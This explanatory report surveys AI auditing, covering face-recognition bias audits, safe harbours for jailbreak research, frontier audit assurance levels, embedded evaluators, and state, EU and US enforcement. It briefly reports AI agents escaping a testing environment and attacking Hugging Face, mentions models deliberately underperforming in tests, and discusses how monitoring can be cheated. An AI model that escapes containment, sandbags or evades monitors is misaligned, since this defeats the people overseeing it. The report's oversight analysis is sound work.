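In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face in a photograph as male or female. Two existing sets of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (80 and 86 percent), so a good average score on them was weak evidence of accuracy on darker-skinned people. The researchers therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker.

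Overall, the three products were right for 88 to 94 percent of faces. They mislabelled at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

This audit could not vary one attribute at a time, because every photograph showed a different person. The European photographs also tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were good and consistent. Error rates were still 24 to 36 percent for darker-skinned women, against 0 to 6 percent for darker-skinned men. Poor photography is unlikely to explain that difference. The cause could still be something other than skin colour itself, and Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the companies' training data may have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting gender.

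The researchers sent their paper to the companies in December 2017 with the company names left out, and published the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product mislabelled, to one decimal place.

| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
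|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6 | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7 | not tested | 31.4 |

### Whether public audits change companies

All three audited companies released new versions within about seven months. The researchers had not given them the test photographs, so the companies could not simply have trained on the researchers' copy, although the photographs came from public websites. Microsoft said that it had changed its training data and its testing. These facts make it likely that the audit had an effect.

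It isn't proof, however. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products might also have been improving, but from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two companies at random; they picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, and Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police. Buolamwini was measuring the effect of her own earlier work, though the published method lets others check the scores.

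Amazon's later results strengthen the case. In October 2019, nine months after the follow-up named Amazon, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Microsoft, Amazon and a third company, Clarifai, on photographs of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). The gap in gender-labelling accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai, which no earlier study had audited. Famous faces may be easier to label than those of members of parliament, but Clarifai's result shows that these photographs could still expose a large gap.

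The same study found a serious limit to this effect. When the software estimated people's ages, the gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon. Raji and colleagues infer that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested. The threat of an audit seems to have improved conduct in the Javanese villages, but the companies seem to have responded to a particular finding, and the possibility of a future test of age estimation apparently did much less.

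*Two-Face* (2021) reports that follow-up audits across the industry kept finding disparities between groups in face software, and that the results varied with the date of the test. It also counts IBM's decision to stop developing facial recognition as a positive effect of such studies. The public cannot tell from an error rate whether to want a product fixed or withdrawn. Raji and colleagues note that labelling people's gender can harm transgender and non-binary people even when the software is accurate by its own standard. They also warn lawmakers against treating a good score on an audit like *Gender Shades* as proof that a product is safe.

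Public audits therefore probably change companies, but only in narrow ways. The best remedy within this approach is for more testers to examine more tasks and retest them regularly, which depends on whether people can do the work without getting into trouble.

### What outside testers need

The photographs in *Gender Shades* were harmless, and the researchers used the products much as a customer would. To test an AI model's safeguards, however, the tester has to request things that the developer forbids. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work, including jailbreaking (getting a model to bypass its safeguards). They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In one case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown what he and a co-author called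 a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator.

Researchers also worried about lawsuits. American law lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer and attempts to bypass technical protections. OpenAI had argued in court that The New York Times's probing of its model amounted to hacking. Longpre and colleagues drew partly on informal conversations with people who do this research, and acknowledge that this left out anyone the risks had already put off. Some who carried on said they had an incentive to study milder problems than the ones that mattered most.

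The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise to protect people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues want two promises from each developer:

- A legal safe harbour, under which the company will not sue.
- A technical safe harbour, under which it will make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and will restore any that it suspends by mistake.

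In return, testers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of whether testers acted in good faith, a role that Meta and Anthropic had under their policies at the time.

One worry is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a person did, so someone who broke the rules would lose it in court. That works well for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but less well for accounts, because a company may have to decide within hours whether to block somebody who is asking about explosives. For account decisions, they suggest that universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers hear appeals. Neither protection, against lawsuits or against account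 blocks, would cover criminal prosecution, which is a matter for governments.

Some protection has followed. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. In the United States, the Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. But Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, observed that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI testing. CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to give people who study flaws in AI protections similar to the Justice Department's. The framework is voluntary,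 so it helps only where companies adopt it.

Testers also need somewhere to report what they find. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, including changes up to August 2025. Forty percent ran a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports of flaws, but 36 percent had no public reporting channel. Among companies that provide AI models, only 8 percent had no channel. Of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 67 percent included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18 percent of those that did not mention them.

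Companies are most willing to hear about flaws that threaten their own systems and property. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine out of ten accepted reports of model extraction, where an attacker copies the model. Only three out of eleven accepted reports of jailbreaks, and one out of seven accepted reports of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Companies have reasons to exclude these. According to Google's policy, a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. A bounty programme that paid for every false statement would soon run out of money. However, most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned harmful content.

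Nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encouraged reports about AI, and some ran a separate channel for them. But even these companies excluded certain kinds of flaw. A tester who finds an excluded flaw may have no option but to publish it, which alerts attackers and the developer at the same time.

Finally, testers need a version of the model that stays the same. If a developer changes a model without notice, a tester who finds a problem in January but not in March can't tell whether the first result was a fluke or the developer has fixed the problem. Nobody else can repeat the January test either, so the audit loses one of its main advantages. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask for continued access to fixed versions. Keeping old models running costs money, but a developer could at least label each version and announce when it will withdraw one.

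### What an ordinary account cannot reach

Outsiders can test only what customers can use. They usually cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model, from a filter on the user's message or from the website around it. Critics argue that black-box access is not enough even for a released product, and a clean result gives little evidence about failures too rare for the test to catch.

The larger limitation of outside testing is that outsiders cannot query models that have not been released. Longpre and colleagues' proposal covers only publicly released systems, but developers also use their own models inside the company, often before release, for work such as writing software. A dangerous fault in one of these models could cause harm before any independent tester had access to it.

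## The case for independent auditors with inside access

An auditor with a company's cooperation can examine models that no customer has used, along with the company's records of how it tested them. Financial audits work roughly like this. A listed company opens its books to an accounting firm, which reads material investors never see and publishes an opinion on whether the accounts are accurate. Investors can rely on the opinion partly because getting it wrong can ruin the firm. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which signed off on the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed as a result.

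Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a detailed plan for doing something similar with AI. In an audit as they define it, outsiders use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They might verify, for example, a claim about how much computing power went into training a model. Besides testing models, they can evaluate how well a company responds to incidents.

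The plan applies to companies whose models are at most a year behind the best available and that keep their models' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) private. Several of the 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems and would gain work if companies adopted the plan.

### Why publishing more is not enough

An auditor can read a developer's internal material in confidence and explain to the public what it means. Publishing everything would in principle let anyone check it, but some details would help criminals get past a model's safeguards, and others are trade secrets. Much of the rest would mean little to non-specialists.

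Brundage and colleagues expect confidential evidence to become more important. Developers may use some dangerous models only internally, and may publish less about their safeguards as more criminals and governments misuse AI. As systems become more complex, or start to deliberately underperform in tests, their outputs will also reveal less about how they work.

The developer already has this evidence, but it also has reasons to interpret it favorably. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a release date. Close-knit teams also tend to dismiss their own doubts. An outsider is less exposed to both problems. Before some recent releases, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found faults that developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outsiders with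 early access catch things that insiders miss. However, these were government bodies testing AI systems, and a private auditor examining a whole company has a harder job.

There is also a commercial argument for independent audits. A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one, but both can make the same claims, and customers can't tell them apart. The careless developer's lower costs then give it an advantage, a problem economists call adverse selection. A rigorous audit would let the careful developer prove its claims, which is bonding in Jensen and Meckling's sense. It could also give insurers the information they need to price the risk of harm from AI, which some of them currently refuse to cover.

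Brundage and colleagues don't think the market would be enough. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not prioritize selling to businesses and may not release their models at all. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

The plan covers four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as criminals using a model to commit fraud or attack computer systems.
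- Unintended behaviour, such as a system that permanently deletes critical files or pursues the wrong goal.
- Failures of information security, including theft of a model's weights or customers' data, and sabotage of the model itself.
- Emergent social phenomena, which are harms that arise from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

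In each category, the auditor checks the company's claims and compares its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues tested the categories on the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. Every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm fitted a category. This suggests that the list is reasonable for present-day problems, but past incidents are a poor guide to risks from much more capable systems. The categories deliberately leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI for analysis.

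The main reason to audit the whole company is that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the danger the company poses. Suppose an auditor tests a developer's public chatbot and correctly finds that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company's engineers may be using an unreleased model with far wider permissions. A month later, the company may relax a filter because it was blocking too many harmless requests. A customer may connect the chatbot to software tools and lead it through innocent-looking steps that together amount to an attack. Or a thief may copy the weights from a poorly guarded research computer and run the model without any filters.

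Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors because someone has treated one part of the company as representative of the whole. Such errors are plausible, since at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, and large developers normally run many versions of their models at once.

To avoid such errors, the lead auditor has to examine the company's models and surrounding software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues propose similar checks for internal auditors, but Brundage and colleagues emphasize hardware more. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing, which is difficult to hide from someone with complete records of the machines. If those machines did far more work than the company's known models can explain, the company either has lost track of its activities or is concealing something.

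Evidence about decision-making helps the auditor judge how much to trust the other evidence. A safety report deserves less weight if its author's bonus depended on the release, or if staff say in interviews that managers routinely skip the final review.

### Four levels of assurance

A three-week test and a three-year investigation can both end in a report that finds no serious problems. To show the difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can give. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

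| Level | Length | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions, and some internal documents about it | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems, samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
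| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any other part of the company | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus the chips themselves and surprise visits to buildings | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

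To see the differences, suppose a developer claims that it tested its new model properly, found it safe enough to release, and has no other model in use that is more dangerous.

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests on the new model through an interface like the one programmers use, with extra options such as switching off the filters. The auditor can also read the model's written reasoning. With this access, the auditor should be able to find a dangerous ability if standard testing methods can bring it out, as well as any obvious conflict between the company's policy and its documents. But the auditor largely has to rely on the company's word about whether it has other models. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level.

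An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the developer's tests to see whether the results are the same. The auditor also checks that the model being audited is the one customers are using, reads the release checklists, and asks staff whether people follow them. These checks can catch negligence and selective reporting of good results. They would probably miss a secret model in a department that the auditor did not sample.

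An auditor at AAL-3 may look into anything, follows major decisions as the company makes them, and has detailed records of how the company uses its computers. The auditor could therefore report that no hidden training run exceeded an agreed size. To get away with a large deception, a company would have to tamper with the monitoring equipment or recruit several people to help.

At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the company is rich, determined and trying to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect its sites at short notice, use special hardware to confirm what its chips have been doing, and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn rewards for revealing undeclared computing. This level is modeled on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

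They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones. They describe AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, and their dates for both depend on significant investment starting soon. These higher levels are difficult to reach because an auditor must prove that nothing is missing. Someone can quickly switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of a building on a USB stick, and ruling this out takes far better evidence than confirming that a test took place.

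The levels available now are therefore much better at finding mistakes than fraud, which limits how much a clean report should reassure anyone. Imagine a reader who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company is hiding a serious fault. If the audit would expose such a fault one time in ten, a clean report should lower that estimate only to about 18 percent. If it would do so eight times in ten, the estimate should fall to about 5 percent. (These numbers are invented, and assume that auditors never find fault with an innocent company.)

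AAL-2 still seems well worth having. A company in a hurry is probably more likely to skip a test or ignore a worrying result than to build a secret model and falsify its computing records. An auditor with a few months and access to staff has a good chance of noticing the more ordinary failures.

### Auditors who stay

An auditor who leaves after three months knows little about what happens after that. Brundage and colleagues mention a simple way to continue monitoring a company by stationing auditors inside it with about the same access as its employees. American regulators already do this at large banks and nuclear power plants.

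On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this arrangement for all frontier developers in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Each company would give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded outside evaluators, who would check whether it followed its safety practices and kept its commitments. The evaluators would also report incidents and help assess alignment, both in finished models and during training.

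Amodei's larger aim was to slow the development of AI so that safety work could keep up. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments then to seek an understanding with China. Companies that agree to slow down have an incentive to cheat, since whoever cheats gets ahead. Embedded evaluators would make cheating harder because they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims (*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

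Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that it was a good idea and that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

A month later, Anthropic announced its first arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require some redactions. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent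 chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries these designs could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share them when there is a strong enough reason. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six evaluators' work.

Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and check whether they behave as intended. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that OpenAI's agents had attacked earlier in the year.

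OpenAI's step towards keeping its pledge has been a pilot on its own terms. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, confirmed that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and proposed five principles for legislation, including one on embedded evaluators and another on testing and auditing. Keeping these two separate makes sense because embedded evaluators mostly monitor, although they can also carry out audits. METR, for instance, will publish risk assessments based on what its team sees.

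METR's position at Anthropic probably falls between assurance levels AAL-2 and AAL-3. Its access is continuing and unusually deep, but an AAL-3 auditor could examine any system, and METR's team cannot. The team also has no legal right to be there. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has given METR. The comparison with banks is weak here, because a bank cannot remove its government examiners. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

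Anthropic would find it embarrassing to expel the evaluators after announcing them so publicly, and customers, competitors and politicians would all ask what the evaluators had found. This makes the arrangement a fairly strong form of bonding while people are paying attention. It would be stronger if Anthropic could not withdraw, which is presumably why Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators.

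### State laws and a federal bill

Several American states had already begun to legislate on audits. The table sets out four measures from 2026, as Transparency Coalition describes them.

| Measure | Who has to act | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier AI | An independent outside audit every year, under rules on access, keeping records and publishing results | Enacted |
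| California SB 813 | The state's Government Operations Agency | Working groups to set standards and procedures for outside auditors | Enacted |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers or conducts AI audits | Entry in a state register of AI auditors | Enacted |
| Virginia HB 797 | A commission of the state legislature | A study, with recommendations, on licensing AI auditors | Enacted; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |

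Illinois is the only one of the three states that directly requires developers to be audited. Its law also requires them to publish a safety framework, update it every year, and issue a report before they release a new or modified frontier model. The framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it protects its systems, and how it governs itself. These duties give an auditor published promises to check against what the company does.

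California has started with the auditors. Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or perform an AI audit without registering, so the state will at least know who is in the business. How competent they are will depend on the standards that emerge from SB 813. These auditors will also need clients. Illinois has in effect started with that side of the problem, and its developers will need competent auditors.

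New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is mainly an earlier type of law, which makes developers explain their safety policies. Brundage and colleagues compared it and a similar Californian law, SB 53, with their own categories of risk. They found that the two laws fully covered information security, only partly covered misuse and unintended behaviour, and did not cover social harms. An auditor who checked a company against the New York law alone would therefore have no grounds to criticise a chatbot for making its users emotionally dependent.

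Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the federal FRONTIER Act bill a meaningful step forward, but warned that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Such records matter because an auditor who examines a March decision in December depends on what somebody wrote down in March, and a memo the company writes after an accident is much weaker evidence.

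The Illinois law goes well beyond the White House Accord, under which six companies promised to hire an external auditor but left the terms open. But the law's "every year" requirement settles only how often audits happen. A yearly audit could be three weeks of tests at AAL-1 or several months of interviews and document checks at AAL-2. In terms of the deterrence condition, Illinois has raised the probability of an audit to 1, but the chance that the audit detects a fault will depend on how thorough the auditors are.

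### When an audit becomes a checklist

These audits could turn into paperwork. Once a company knows what the auditor looks for, it can satisfy the auditor without becoming any safer, an example of Goodhart's Law. Standards also take years to revise, while AI systems change within months, so a checklist may describe the dangers of earlier models.

Olken's study of Javanese roads is a warning, since the auditors mostly reported procedural faults while much of the money still went missing. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge similar failings in financial auditing. Its focus on procedure can lead auditors to overlook larger problems, and the public tends to believe a clean audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less.

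One proposal is to fix the goals of an audit but let auditors design their own tests and widen the investigation when they find something suspicious. The best precedent is penetration testing, in which a company hires security specialists to break into its systems. A specialist with a checklist would confirm only that the listed protections are in place, whereas a penetration tester also looks for weaknesses that aren't on the list. But if every auditor can choose the methods, a company can shop around for a lenient auditor.

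To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors. Accredited auditors would all need a basic knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify in specialities such as cybersecurity or biological risks. Because qualified auditors are scarce, people without accreditation could still help with limited technical tasks. The plan relies partly on university researchers who already have the technical skills and might welcome the extra income.

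They would also create a body to audit the auditors. The United States created a similar body for finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after the Enron scandal. The AI version would be a non-profit organisation whose standards would need government approval. It would inspect auditors' work, and could fine them or take away their accreditation. To keep it independent of the companies and the auditors, people from outside both industries would hold a significant share of the seats on its board, and several governments could have the power to appoint and remove members.

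Accreditation seems the weaker half of this reply. It shows that an auditor knows how to do the work, but a well-qualified auditor can do a superficial audit as easily as anyone else. Repeat audits are more promising. The oversight body has a different auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and if the second auditor finds a serious fault that the first one missed, the body has direct evidence of bad work. Repeat audits still fail when the company has hidden the same evidence from both auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore also suggest that independent teams try to cheat the monitoring systems, for example by running a secret model to see whether anyone notices. Such a test would come closest to what Olken's engineers did when they dug up the roads.

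Financial auditing is only a partly encouraging precedent, because Brundage and colleagues concede that conflicts of interest among accountants outlasted the reforms that followed Enron. An AI oversight board would also need new laws before it could punish anyone, and passing them may take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues propose that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public reports, at least quarterly, on how many audits take place and how good they are. One useful measure would be how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

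Strict oversight could also drive auditors away from the work that matters most. Audit organisations are usually far smaller than the companies they examine, and a single lawsuit over a critical report could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to turn down the riskiest systems for this reason. They favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow recognised good practice, but warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor would be liable when something goes wrong.

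## The case for public authority over private audit

An independent auditor can find a serious fault in an AI system but have no way to make the developer fix it. The developer may dispute the finding or release the system anyway. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out, for example, that no federal agency supervises compliance with the White House Accord. People who favour public authority conclude that a government body must be able to demand evidence and order changes.

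Under the deterrence condition, even an audit that is sure to happen and detects every fault deters nobody if the penalty F is zero. In practice F is rarely zero, because a company can lose customers after a bad report, and face-recognition companies improved their systems after *Gender Shades*. Bad publicity has less effect on a developer that uses its most dangerous models only internally.

In *AI Auditing* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some led to accountability, and that the outcome depended on the institutions around an audit as well as its design. The review can't prove why some audits succeeded, since those audits may have had easier targets.

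Miranda Bogen led responsible AI strategy at Meta before founding the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. She argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)).

### Audits as a source of legitimacy

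In Britain during the 1980s and early 1990s, audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that this growth was due more to a demand for reassurance than to evidence that audits worked.

An auditor can't watch every operation in a hospital, and usually couldn't judge the surgeon's work, so the auditor checks whether the hospital has a system for controlling quality and whether its records show that staff follow it. Power calls this the control of control. Organisations respond by producing the records. Some set up a department to satisfy the auditors while the real work carries on as before, which Power calls decoupling. In others, staff start choosing work that will look good in the audit. When a scandal reveals that an audit missed something, people usually blame the auditor and order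 more audits, and they rarely question auditing itself.

The White House Accord is open to the same problem, because it requires the external auditor to assess whether a company's controls work. A developer could hold a safety meeting before every release, keep detailed minutes and pass the audit, even if everyone at the meeting knew the release would go ahead regardless.

Power's case rests on history and interpretation rather than measurements of what audits achieve. Olken's results in Java count against the strongest version of it, since audits that found mostly procedural faults still seem to have reduced theft. Power's point about reassurance is harder to answer, since someone who reads a clean report often doesn't know what the auditor left out.

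Reassurance can also weaken the law. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that evaluations can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Some governments are also considering legal benefits for companies that pass evaluations. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut enacted a pilot in spring 2026 under which certification by an approved private body would help a company in court but not fully shield it. Someone injured by a fault the certifier missed might then have a weaker case than if nobody had checked the company.

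Bogen and two co-authors similarly warn in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". They don't oppose outside assessment. Their companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, says it could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise.

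Their September paper warns about capture, where an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about the industry's influence on American policy. Fifteen of them described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers take up. Interviews like these show how capture might happen, but they don't measure how often it does.

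The paper also warns about "regulatory moats", rules so expensive to follow that they keep new competitors out. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million. That is negligible for a company with billions in revenue, but a fifth of the budget of a start-up spending $5 million a year.

Finally, Broadband Breakfast reports the paper's concern that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. An auditor who tested only for the threats named in the White House Accord could approve a model for sorting job applications without checking whether it rejects women more often than men.

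### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City already requires audits for that kind of bias. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. They must:

- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias no more than a year before they use it;
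- publish a summary of the results;
- notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the rate at which the tool selects its members by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability.

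*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it plays a dominant part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no such tool. The Center for Democracy and Technology says the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

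New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose fines of up to $1,500 for a repeat violation, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. But the department relied mainly on complaints, and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators failed to direct 75 percent of them correctly. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

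The city had set up what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm, a system that relies on complaints from the people affected, but hardly anyone could use it. Rejected applicants rarely know whether software ranked them, let alone whether the employer had it audited. The law supports the argument that publishing an audit is not enough, but it also weakens the argument that legal power solves the problem, because the city could fine employers yet made little effort to find out which ones had broken the law.

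### What a public body can compel

The European Commission has much stronger powers over companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce their duties under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to show whether a company has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then order the company to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the market.

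The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving false information or refusing access. If a developer refuses to give records to a private auditor, the auditor can only report the refusal or resign. Public power can therefore increase both the chance of detecting a fault and the penalty for it.

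However, for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, the Act relies heavily on technical standards and companies' internal assessments. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* warns that this moves regulatory power towards private actors, and calls for independent third-party audits of these systems.

The UK AI Security Institute has considerable technical skill but cannot compel developers to do anything. It is part of a government department and tests unreleased models only if their developers agree. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that the institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The institute also found that the expert time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. If a developer refused to provide a model,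 or released one despite a bad result, the institute could inform ministers or the public but could not stop the release.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works through voluntary agreements. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a government review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight either.

The American government can act forcefully by other means. In June 2026, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. No private auditor could have forced that suspension. But the government lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, and outsiders had little chance to judge whether either decision was right. Ramzanali and Lenhart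 would prefer a new expert agency that enforces rules on safety testing and other matters.

### Investigations and lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued the company on 16 November. The suit concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

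According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. The state also claims that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

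California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, but the main threat to OpenAI is having to change its conduct and give up profits.

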